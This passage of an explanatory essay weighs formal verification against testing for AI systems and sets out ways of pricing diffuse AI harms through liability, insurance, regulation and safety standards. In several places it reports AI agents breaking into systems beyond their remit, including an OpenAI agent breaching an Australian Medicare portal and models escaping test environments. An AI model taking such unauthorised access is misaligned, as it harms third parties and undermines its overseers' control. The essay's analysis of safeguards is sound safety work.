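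Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Engineers can also make the model cautious by allowing for any pedestrian movement up to a certain speed, rather than predicting what the pedestrian will do, and then prove that the car is safe for all of these movements. But a car designed for every possible movement may have to drive very slowly.

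Another reply is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must understand the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. This argument is weaker than it sounds because an attacker only needs to be right about one plan, whereas a proof needs a world model that is accurate for everything the system is permitted to do.

Supporters also point out that physics has precise laws. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the best current theories completely accurate in some domains. Tegmark and Omohundro want to formalise the chain of approximations that physicists use, with limits on the error at each step. This could work for a lock or a motor, but it helps less with a living cell, because nobody can completely measure the cell's starting state.

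The best way to handle complexity is to design systems that are easy to verify. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to discover useful methods and turn them into ordinary code that can be formally verified. They do not expect engineers to prove much about large neural networks. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such code could compete with neural networks at the tasks networks do best, so companies would probably keep using networks for those tasks.

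Some of the objections also miss the narrower proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues list several guarantees that need no simulation of the human body, including computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and DNA synthesis machines that cannot make certain pathogens. For such a machine, the specification could be:

for every order x, if the machine makes x, then x contains no sequence on the forbidden list

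Engineers could prove this about the machine's software without knowing any biology. The proof would not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list. Both papers contain broad and narrow proposals, and critics are right that the broad version is far out of reach. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples also include an AI system that would verifiably stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems.

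### How much can a perfect software proof achieve?

Formally checking one part of a system does not verify the rest. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to look for flaws in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could not show that the parachute would open or that no transistor would fail.

About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. A perfect proof of the software would therefore cut the chance of failure from 50% to 40% at most. The reduction would probably be smaller, because some software failures come from wrong specifications, as some of the missed errors on the Core i7 did.

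The proof can still be a good investment. If a mission costs $1bn, the most it could save on average is:

50% × 20% × $1bn = $100m

The space agency should pay $10m for such a proof, but it should not describe the mission as proved safe. Likewise, if 5% of the expected loss from an AI product comes from unauthorised access to files, a perfect permission checker leaves the other 95% unchanged.

### What have the research programmes delivered?

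The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI systems, and hoped to provide the kind of safety guarantees people expect from nuclear power and passenger aircraft.

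ARIA has since narrowed the plan. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he stopped the machine-learning part of the programme because he expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18m set aside for this work into tools for modelling and proof. It also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

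Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the May 2026 programme plan *Safeguarded AI* that international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

The results so far are mostly foundational. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the mathematical projects as ended and others as still active. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, modelled their processes mathematically, and is now developing products with industrial partners. ARIA once said that success would depend on showing that a gatekeeper works in a safety-critical setting, but it cancelled the round of projects that would have come closest to doing so.

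ARIA's programme now concentrates on software, where specifications are easier to write. Dalrymple's preferred demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA made the change mainly because of the speed of AI progress, so the change does not show that broad guarantees are impossible.

The best practical evidence is older and also concerns software. In a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, attackers tried to break into real systems protected by verified components, including the seL4 microkernel. Ammann reports that the components withstood the attacks, even on a helicopter built to carry a crew.

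The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) warns that investment in formal methods will not make AI more secure unless somebody directs it at security problems.

### Proving the parts around a model

Companies can already apply proof to the ordinary software that controls what a model can do. For a program that checks permissions, the specification could be:

for every file f that the model opens, f is on the list its user approved

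Suppose a model may open files only in a folder called "reports". If it requests "../salaries", the two dots mean "go up one level", and a checker that looks only at the starting folder may allow the request. This mistake is common, and a proof would rule it out for every possible file name.

*May-June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) describes a tool that applies this idea to programs written by a language model. The tool attaches a condition to each dangerous operation, such as opening a file, and the model must prove that the condition holds. Users do not have to write formal logic. In a case study, the model's first attempt produced code that provably avoided this kind of mistake, using 3,350 tokens.

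Spending limits are also easy to specify, but systems can easily fail to enforce them. Suppose an AI agent has a limit of $1,000 and has spent $900. It makes two payments of $80 at the same moment. Each check reads $900, calculates a new total of $980 and approves the payment, so the agent spends $1,060 in total. To rule this out, engineers can prove that the total starts below the limit and that no step can take it above, whatever order the steps happen in. The proof will fail until they make checking and recording a payment one indivisible step.

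A limit like this works even when nobody knows whether the agent is overspending because it misunderstood its instructions, because a criminal tricked it, or for some other reason. If 10,000 customers each set a limit of $1,000, the agents cannot spend more than $10m in total. The proof therefore caps one part of the loss L without requiring a specification of good judgement.

Isolating AI models during testing has become urgent. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to its production database. Four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached other organisations' systems. A company can specify that no data may leave a test environment except through an approved channel. Proving that the environment meets this specification would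 stop an agent from escaping through a software flaw, but not from misusing an approved channel.

Designers can build some limits into hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest chips that need a steady supply of digital tokens to keep running, so whoever issues the tokens can shut down an AI system by withholding them. Young proposes physical limits that hold regardless of what the software does. Such limits still depend on the physical device, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware underneath.

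A buyer also needs evidence that the proof is about the product in use. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a supplier could provide a valid proof about a different version.

### Which harms remain?

Proving that an agent stays within its permissions does not rule out harm it can do by using them. An agent allowed to send email can send a fraudulent message, and an agent with a $1,000 spending limit can waste all $1,000. Tegmark and Omohundro want to formalise the principle of least privilege, under which a program can reach only what it needs for its legitimate purpose. Engineers can prove that a program enforces a list of permissions, but people have to decide what the program needs and which purposes are legitimate.

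Harm to other people's systems is harder to rule out than harm to one's own. An agent may send a series of ordinary requests to a stranger's server and trigger a flaw that nobody knew about. A proof that this can't happen would need an exact description of the server, including the undiscovered flaw. The company running the agent could block all outside requests instead, but the agent would then be useless for many jobs.

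Many harms from AI fall outside the scope of a permission checker because they require no special access. A chatbot that cannot open files, spend money or reach the internet can still give bad medical advice, encourage a delusion or mislead a voter.

Testers can measure some harms from AI by asking people to judge a sample of its answers. But the judges see only the text, and much of the harm depends on who reads it and what that person does next.

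## How can diffuse harms from AI be priced?

Intel took a single charge of $475m to replace its faulty Pentium chips, and that figure can be used directly as the loss L in the decision rule. Bad advice from a chatbot, by contrast, causes diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly over many people or a long time that no single victim, bill or cause is easy to identify. Pricing it requires counting the cases, showing that an AI system caused them, valuing each one and adding up the values. The total still matters little to a company if other people bear the loss.

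### Counting the cases

A design error stays in the chip, where engineers can find it, but an AI agent may cause harm once, on a stranger's computer, without anyone noticing. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the message the next afternoon.

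Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems, mostly from news stories and voluntary disclosures. No database could have listed the Medicare breach before OpenAI disclosed it. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to publish these incidents. If entries double in a year, incidents may have doubled, or companies may have reported more of them.

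Researchers can estimate how many incidents a database misses by comparing it with a second one. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents, another lists 40, and 12 appear in both. The first database includes 12 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it lists 30% of all incidents, the true number is 60 / 0.3, or 200. This assumes the two databases are compiled independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Neither will contain harm that the victim never recognised, as when a user followed bad medical advice and blamed the result on bad luck.

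### Establishing the cause

A large survey can count people who are worse off without showing why. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by Gallup and a research group at Boston Children's Hospital. The third who had used AI as a companion reported more loneliness than the others. According to Pplware's *Amigos reais ou virtuais?*, their odds of being very lonely were about 70% higher, even after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

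Suppose that 25% of young people who don't use AI companions are very lonely, which means odds of 1 to 3. If the odds are 70% higher among users, about 36% of them are very lonely. If AI companions caused the whole difference, they would make about 110,000 of every million young users very lonely. But lonely people may be more likely to turn to AI, in which case the true number could be zero. It could even be negative, because some experiments have found that AI companions reduce loneliness, at least over a week. The researchers say their findings cannot settle the question. Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026) reports that the samples were not random in 14 of the 16 countries, so even the size of the difference is uncertain.

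A randomised trial could establish whether AI companions cause severe loneliness, but small effects require very large trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 27%, researchers would need about 15,000 participants, half of them assigned to use a companion. For a rise from 25% to 25.2%, they would need about 1.5 million. An effect that small would still make 100,000 people severely lonely if 50 million used the product.

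Even when AI has clearly caused harm, it may be impossible to say whose AI it was, because many people use several chatbots. California's supreme court faced a similar problem in 1980 with a drug made by many companies. It allowed victims who could not identify the maker of their pills to claim from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This approach compensates victims but weakens each company's incentive to be careful. Suppose chatbots cause $100m of harm a year, and a company with 30% of the market buys a proof that prevents $10m of it. The company's bill falls from $30m to $27m (30% of $90m), so it saves only $3m by preventing $10m of harm.

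### Valuing each case

Economists price small risks of death with the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10m to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that American agencies routinely use values of about $10m or more when they set safety policy. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of contributing to two deaths that a better check would prevent, the check is worth 5% × 2 × $10m, or $1m, counting only those deaths.

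The value of a statistical life covers only deaths, so it can't be used to price loneliness or a false belief. It also comes from choices about very small risks, so it can't simply be scaled up to large ones. Somebody who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may not be able to pay $5m to avoid a 50% chance.

Economists can price other harms by willingness to pay. They ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm, or observe what they already pay, for example for a more private email service. This method helps explain the Australian government's reaction to the Medicare breach. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese calls the incident "completely unacceptable" but describes its direct implications as minor. The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and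 OpenAI found no evidence that it had read patients' records.

Albanese added that a similar incident elsewhere might have more serious implications, and a price can include that possibility. In 2024 the prescription service MediSecure disclosed an attack that had exposed the personal and health information of about 12.9 million people, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If each person would have paid $10 to prevent it, the loss was $129m. If one in 100 breaches like OpenAI's caused a loss that large, the expected cost per breach would be about $1.3m, even though most would do almost no damage.

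The $10 and the one in 100 are both invented, and a survey could improve only the $10. Respondents may not know what a criminal could do with their medical records. Their answers also depend on the wording, because someone who would pay only $10 to keep a record private might refuse $100 to release it. Poorer people can afford to pay less, so the same harm gets a lower price when it happens to them.

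Court awards and settlements are prices that somebody has paid, but they come from a small and unusual group of victims. Suppose courts award $2m for a serious injury, but only one victim in 50 can prove what happened. The company would pay an average of $40,000 per injury, and an analyst who used that figure for L would miss 98% of the harm. Settlements are even harder to interpret because the terms are often confidential and the amount also reflects legal fees, publicity and each side's fear of losing.

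An insurance premium is based on the insurer's estimate of expected claims, and the insurer loses money if that estimate is too low. If $10m of cover costs $130,000 a year and the insurer adds 30% for its expenses and profit, the expected claims are $100,000 a year, which implies a 1% annual chance of a full claim. The premium leaves out harm above the $10m limit and harm for which nobody can make the customer pay. If a million users each lose $10 and none sues, the insurer pays nothing.

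In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. Insurers that use these clauses may expect large losses, or they may have too little data to set a price. One worry is that a single fault in a model used by thousands of customers could lead to thousands of claims at once. House fires are easier to insure because most happen independently.

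### Adding up small harms

Tiny harms to many people can add up to more than the cost of a recall. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) says that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social ties with AI. If 250 million adults are online, that is about 67 million people. If each of them would pay $10 a year to avoid a harm, the total is about $670m a year, well above Intel's Pentium charge.

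But any error in the value per person is also multiplied by 67 million, and it is unclear whether the average user is harmed or helped. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026), which conducted the survey, found that many users report comfort, confidence and good advice. More than a third say that their AI companion agrees with them too much, and a majority expect AI to deepen loneliness. If the average user gains $30 of comfort a year and suffers $10 of harm, the product does more good than harm. A proof or a better test that removed the harm without reducing the comfort would still be worth up to $670m a year. The benefits therefore matter when deciding whether to offer the product, but they should not be counted in L for a particular safety measure.

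A sum also doesn't show how harm is distributed. At $10m per life, 67 deaths have the same price as a $10 nuisance for 67 million people. Many people would spend more to prevent the deaths. An analyst who agrees has to give extra weight to severe harms, but there is no standard figure for that weight.

Governments combine these methods in impact assessments to judge proposed rules. Suppose a rule would make 50 companies spend $6m each on proving that their permission checkers work, at a total cost of $300m, and would prevent $25m of harm a year for 20 years. The harm prevented adds up to $500m, but governments discount future benefits, counting a dollar next year as worth less than a dollar today. American agencies have long used rates of 3% and 7%. The benefits are worth about $372m at the 3% rate, which is more than the rule costs, but only about $265m at 7%, which is less.

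Discounting affects delayed harms most. A $1bn harm 50 years from now counts as $228m today at a 3% discount rate and $34m at 7%. Assessments also tend to describe effects such as a loss of public trust without putting a figure on them, and a reader who compares only the totals will treat those effects as zero. Australia carried out a rapid review after the Medicare breach and accepted all 18 recommendations. It had not released the full report when it announced this in November, so outsiders could not check whether officials had put a price on the harm.

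### Pricing a catastrophe

Economists have used the value of a statistical life to price the risk that AI kills everyone. At $10m per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per person. Jones uses 1% as a cautious benchmark. In one survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

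How much to spend depends on how well the money works. Writing s for the share of national income spent on reducing the risk, Jones derives:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01, a deliberately low value. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10m is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. A country should therefore spend almost 2% of its income on reducing the risk.

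Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third, it was zero because the risk was so low or so hard to reduce that even the first dollar would have saved less than a dollar's worth of life. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1% and his other central assumptions are unchanged, the best level of spending is zero. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put the sensible minimum at 1% of American GDP, or more than $310bn a year.

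Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a higher figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that a government acting in everyone's interest would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even a risk of about 1%. They assume that this payment removes the danger completely, whereas Jones allows for spending that works badly.

The results also depend on how quickly extra wealth loses value as people get richer. In slides on a related question, Jones (2025) asks what one-time risk of extinction people should accept for much faster economic growth. Under the logarithmic rule described earlier, the answer is 33%. With somewhat stronger aversion to risk, it falls to 2% or less, because a rich person gains little from more goods and a lot from more years of life. If AI would also halve death rates from disease, the acceptable risk rises to about 25%. None of these figures comes from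 new evidence about AI.

An extinction risk can also dominate the calculation for an ordinary decision. The lives of 340 million Americans, valued at $10m each, come to $3.4 quadrillion. Suppose the $6m proof, which has a benefit of $8.5m, would also halve a one-in-100-million chance that an error in the component leads to the death of everyone in the country. Its benefit would rise by $17m to $25.5m, and two-thirds of that total would depend on a guessed probability. A guess of one in 10 billion would add only $170,000. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the chance is below one in 100 million would take about 300 million trials.

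Critics conclude that such probabilities should be left out of the calculation, since anyone can justify any expense by imagining a large enough disaster. But if 10,000 components each carry an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined chance is about 1%, and a company that assessed each component separately and ignored small probabilities would miss it. The critics' objection only partly applies to Jones's argument, because he starts from a risk of 1%, which is no smaller than many risks that governments already act on. But he estimates a budget for reducing the risk as a whole, so anyone who wants to spend part of it on a proof still has to show how the component could contribute to a catastrophe and how the proof would prevent that. An analyst who can't do this should at least show the proof's benefit with and without counting the catastrophic loss.

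### Who bears the loss?

A company that acts in its own interest counts only the losses it expects to pay. In the $6m example, preventing recalls accounted for $7m of the $8.5m benefit. If half of the $500m recall loss falls on other people, the benefit to the company is:

2% × 70% × $250m + $1.5m = $5m

The company therefore declines the proof, although society would have gained $2.5m from it. The gap between the company's interest and society's is usually wider with diffuse harms, because a chatbot company may pay almost nothing for the harm its bad advice does.

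Competition makes the problem worse. Jones compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a bad result for all. Each company can reason that it should race because the others will race whatever it does, and because it may be safer than they are.

A company with limited assets may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes, even where the law makes it responsible. Character.AI, which lets people talk to chatbots that play characters, was valued at $1bn in 2023. Parents in several American states sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and in some cases led them to take their own lives. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed in early 2026 to settle several of these cases, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

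Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. According to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*, it was losing $8m to $9m a month, mainly on computing and staff, and estimated its assets at between $50m and $100m. It hoped to settle all remaining legal claims, including those by state governments, within the bankruptcy. Disney agreed to pay $20m for a licence to its intellectual property, and the company sought a buyer. The lawsuits were only one of its difficulties, and courts have not established that its chatbots caused the deaths. But anyone who wins a claim against a bankrupt company has to share what is left with its other creditors. At $10m per life, $100m would cover ten deaths. Claimants may recover more if they can also sue a richer partner, as the families did with Google.

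The limit on what a company can pay affects its decisions long before any bankruptcy. Suppose a company with $100m in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm. The expected harm is $10m, but the company can lose at most $100m, so its own expected loss is $1m. It will refuse to pay $6m for a proof that removes the risk entirely. The threat of a larger fine would not change this, since the company could not pay that either.

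### Liability

Stricter liability would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the company failed to take reasonable care. If most of its competitors rely on testing, a court may well decide that testing was reasonable, and the company pays nothing for an error that a proof would have caught. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, so it has a reason to buy any check that costs less than the harm it prevents. Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that American law already holds people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers strictly liable, and he wants it to treat the most advanced AI similarly.

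Compensation cannot cover a disaster that bankrupts the company or kills the people who would sue. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for smaller accidents that reveal a larger danger. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10tn catastrophe, an expected loss of $100m. It also has a 1% chance of causing a related $20m accident. To make the company face the full $100m in advance, a court would have to add punitive damages of $100m / 1%, or $10bn, to the compensation for the accident.

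That is 500 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times. A court would also need an estimate of the chance and cost of a catastrophe that has never happened. Lowering the estimated chance from one in 100,000 to one in a million would cut the damages from $10bn to $1bn.

Companies might also respond by preventing small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. If the company in the example prevented nine-tenths of its small accidents this way, its expected punitive damages would fall from $100m to $10m. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes imposing the heaviest damages for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. This would improve the incentive, but courts would then have to estimate how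 the two risks are connected.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung see liability as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem, that AI companies impose risks on other people. He is right that liability leaves the choice between formal verification and testing to the companies, which know their own products best. But liability works only when victims can identify the harm, prove its cause and find it worth suing, so it works least well for diffuse harms. Group lawsuits can make small claims worth pursuing, since one lawyer can claim $10 each for a million people, but they don't help victims identify the harm or prove its cause.

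### Compulsory insurance

Mandatory insurance can deal with companies that have too few assets to cover the harm they might cause. If the law requires the company in the earlier example, with $100m and a 1% chance of causing $1bn of harm, to insure the full amount, an insurer that adds 30% to the expected loss will charge $13m. A proof that prevents 70% of the risk would cut the premium by $9.1m to $3.9m, so the company would now be willing to pay $6m for it. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of a talk by Weil describes a framework that combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities.

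This works only if the insurer can tell a good proof from a useless one. It would have to read the specification, check the assumptions and estimate s and d, which even Intel could judge only from long experience. An insurer that can't do this will charge careful and careless companies the same premium, so the careful ones will gain nothing from their proofs. Insurers also have no record of past claims for rare disasters. If they refuse to offer the required cover, a compulsory scheme becomes a ban on the product. That may be too strict for a small developer, and it is hard to justify if insurers refuse only because they lack data. No insurer could pay for the largest catastrophes, so governments would bear those losses whatever the policy said.

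### Regulation

Regulators can act before anyone is hurt and without tracing a harm to one victim. Australia plans a dedicated AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for breaching safety rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. The country's rapid review also suggested making it an offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Compulsory reporting would also improve incident counts, provided companies do not hide incidents to avoid the penalties. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report on time can expect some protection.

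The main weakness of a mandate is that a regulator knows less than the companies about where the risks are. Suppose it orders each of 50 companies to buy a $6m proof, which prevents $20m of harm at ten of them and $1m at each of the other 40. The rule costs $300m and prevents $240m of harm. Applied to only the ten riskiest companies, it would cost $60m and prevent $200m. A rule that requires "formal verification" without saying what to prove is worse, because companies can then choose whichever property is easiest to prove. The regulator needs experts to write a useful specification, and the Australian Computer Society has already asked where the government will find people capable of testing high-risk models.

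Passing laws also takes time. Australia does not expect to introduce its AI legislation until 2027, and TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that its earlier technology rules have angered the American government. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI to pay for safety research. A government could collect this tax without knowing each product in detail. But careful and careless companies would pay the same amount per chip, so the tax would fund better proofs without giving companies a reason to use them.

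These measures can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A regulator could require incident reports, which would give insurers data, while liability covered harms that the rules had missed. But the measures can also overlap. If a company already pays for a harm through its premiums, a fine for the same expected harm would push it to spend too much on prevention.

### Should some harms have no price?

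Some people object to pricing these harms at all, because a price implies that a company may cause harm as long as it pays. Many people think nobody should be able to buy the right to encourage a child to self-harm, read a patient's records or rig an election. Willingness to pay is a poor measure in such cases, because a patient's right to privacy does not depend on how much the patient could afford to pay for it. Offering to pay for the damage also does not undo a crime. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said of the Medicare breach: "We would prosecute humans who did such hacking."

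Supporters of pricing answer that safety budgets are limited, so companies and governments put an implicit price on harm even when they refuse to state one. A company that turns down a $6m proof with a 20% chance of preventing one death has decided not to spend $30m per expected life saved. If it then spends $50m per life on another safety measure, it could save more people by moving the money to such proofs. The value of a statistical life is also a price for reducing small risks to many people, so a value of $10m does not mean that anyone may kill a particular person for that amount.

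The objection is therefore strongest against treating a price as permission to cause harm. Governments can ban an AI company from breaking into other people's computers, whatever the damage, and the company can still use an estimated loss to decide how much to spend on making its agents comply. For that purpose, an estimate of $1.3m per breach would be a minimum, because it leaves out the wrong done to the portal's owners.

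## How can the choice be made when the harm has no agreed price?

People who disagree about what a harm costs may still agree that it costs more than a certain amount. A company can therefore ask whether the cost of the harm could plausibly exceed the break-even loss, ΔC / (p × s × d), without settling on an exact L.

Suppose a company is considering two proofs that would cost $2m each. After the planned testing, each component still has a 1% chance of causing a serious loss. The first component is a permission checker, which has a short specification, so its proof would prevent 80% of these losses. The break-even loss is:

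$2m / (0.01 × 0.8) = $250m

The second is a large language model. A proof could cover only something narrow, such as a small network that screens users' requests, and would prevent 1% of the losses:

$2m / (0.01 × 0.01) = $20bn

If the checker protects the files of 100 million customers, a leak of every file would cost more than $250m as long as the average customer would pay over $2.50 to prevent it. Two people who price the harm at $5 and $50 per customer can therefore both support the proof. With a million customers, the price would have to exceed $250 each, so both would reject the proof. The $20bn figure for the language model is more than 40 times Intel's Pentium charge.

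### Which input changes the decision?

The next table changes one input at a time and shows the resulting break-even losses.

| Input | Range | Permission checker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ΔC | $1m to $4m | $125m to $500m | $10bn to $40bn |
| p | 5% to 0.1% | $50m to $2.5bn | $4bn to $200bn |
| s × d, checker | 0.95 to 0.6 | $211m to $333m | |
| s × d, language model | 0.1 to 0.001 | | $2bn to $200bn |

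Suppose the company expects a loss of about $500m. For the permission checker, only a change in p could clearly reverse the decision, because the proof stops being worthwhile once p falls below 0.5%. For the language model, no value in the table lowers the break-even loss to $500m. To break even at that loss, the proof would have to prevent 40% of the losses or cost only $50,000.

Doubling ΔC has the same effect as halving p, s or d, so the input the company knows least about matters most. For the checker that input is usually p, and for the language model it is s.

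The company can choose between two ways of preventing the same loss without knowing L. If $2m of extra testing would prevent 10% of the language model's losses and the proof would prevent only 1%, the testing prevents ten times as much, whether the loss is $1m or $1tn. The company needs L only to decide whether to spend the $2m at all.

### How do safety standards decide?

Safety engineers assign each component to a class, usually according to how much damage a failure could do, and rarely price the harm. A standard then lists suitable methods for each class. These standards include ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft software (with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333), DO-254 for aircraft electronic hardware, and the Common Criteria for computer security.

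| Standard | Formal methods | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, software | Recommended at the top two of four levels | Highly recommended at every level |
| DO-178C with DO-333 | Optional, with credit in place of some tests | Needed for whatever the proof does not cover |
| DO-254 | One option for extra verification at the top two levels | Needed to check the requirements |
| Common Criteria | A formal security model required at the top two of seven levels | Required at every level |

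For cars, engineers rate the severity of possible injuries from 1 to 3, how often the dangerous situation arises from 1 to 4, and how hard it would be for the driver to keep control from 1 to 3. The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. *How to stay out of the news with ISO26262 compliant verification* gives the full table, which amounts to adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, ordinary quality management is enough.

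ISO (2018) recommends formal verification of the software's overall structure and individual units at levels C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at levels A and B. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) points out that the standard does not consider formal methods at other stages of design. The standard therefore gives no advice on proofs about a car and its controller working together, although such proofs are closer to what passengers care about.

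Companies can still use proof to replace some testing. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* describes a process in which engineers do not test requirements that they have formally proved. They test the remaining requirements, inspect the code and run integration tests. The paper is NVIDIA's own argument that its process complies with the standard.

Neural networks fit ISO 26262, the car safety standard, badly. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calculates that without a specification, only about half of the recommended verification and testing methods still apply. It proposes that engineers use an ordinary program whenever they can completely specify the requirement. For example, they could replace "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres", which they cannot completely specify, with "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which they can specify and which includes the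 pedestrians. The substitution fails if the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit. Salako and Muhammad note that a newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends the car standards to AI components.

Aircraft software has the clearest rules for giving proof credit toward certification. Engineers normally measure how much of the code their tests run, but a proof does not run the code. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes the four checks that DO-333 substitutes. Engineers must justify every assumption, show that the requirements define an output for every input, rule out unintended links between inputs and outputs, and look for code that serves no requirement. The last check must be done by review or another non-formal analysis.

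Airbus replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380, A350 and A400M. Its engineers still tested how the functions worked together and checked that the compiler had preserved the proved properties. Moy and Ledinot report that the total effort was still lower than with testing, mainly because the proofs made maintenance easier. Their article's writers included employees of Airbus and of a supplier of proof tools. Less experienced companies may need more help, and NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* came from a project to provide it.

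For aircraft hardware, measuring code coverage is a cheaper alternative to proof. Butka (2015), in *Advanced Verification Methods for Safety-Critical Airborne Electronic Hardware*, reports that companies usually meet the extra requirements at the top two levels this way, because automated tools exist for it. He cites a microprocessor project in which coverage measurements directly exposed only 4% of the bugs. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, accepts the measurement in *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) but warns that it does not show whether the tests cover the requirements completely.

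A hardware proof also does little to reduce paperwork. Simple devices need much less documentation than complex ones, but FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (2022) explains that a complex device remains complex even if engineers have verified it exhaustively by formal analysis. The documentation savings for simple devices therefore do not reduce ΔC.

Security evaluation comes closest to the break-even rule. Common Criteria (2022) describes its sixth level, the first to require a formal model, as suitable where "the value of the protected assets justifies the additional costs". The seventh level adds formal descriptions of the design. It is currently practical only for products with tightly focused security functions, which could include a permission checker but not a language model.

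### Spending until the cost is grossly disproportionate

British law can require an employer to take a health or safety measure that costs more than its benefit is worth. The employer may reject a practicable measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces this rule, traces it to a 1949 court case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*.

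HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Removing the risk for 25 years is worth £9,283 at HSE's 2003 values, which include about £1.34m per death. HSE considers it unlikely that the company would have to spend more than 10 times that amount in this case, so it might reasonably have to spend up to about £93,000.

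HSE has no formula for the factor. Its nuclear specialists start from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Writing F for the factor, the break-even loss becomes:

ΔC / (F × p × s × d)

A factor of 10 lowers the figure to $25m for the permission checker and $2bn for the language model. These figures are only illustrations, because the British rule covers health and safety, not harms such as leaked files.

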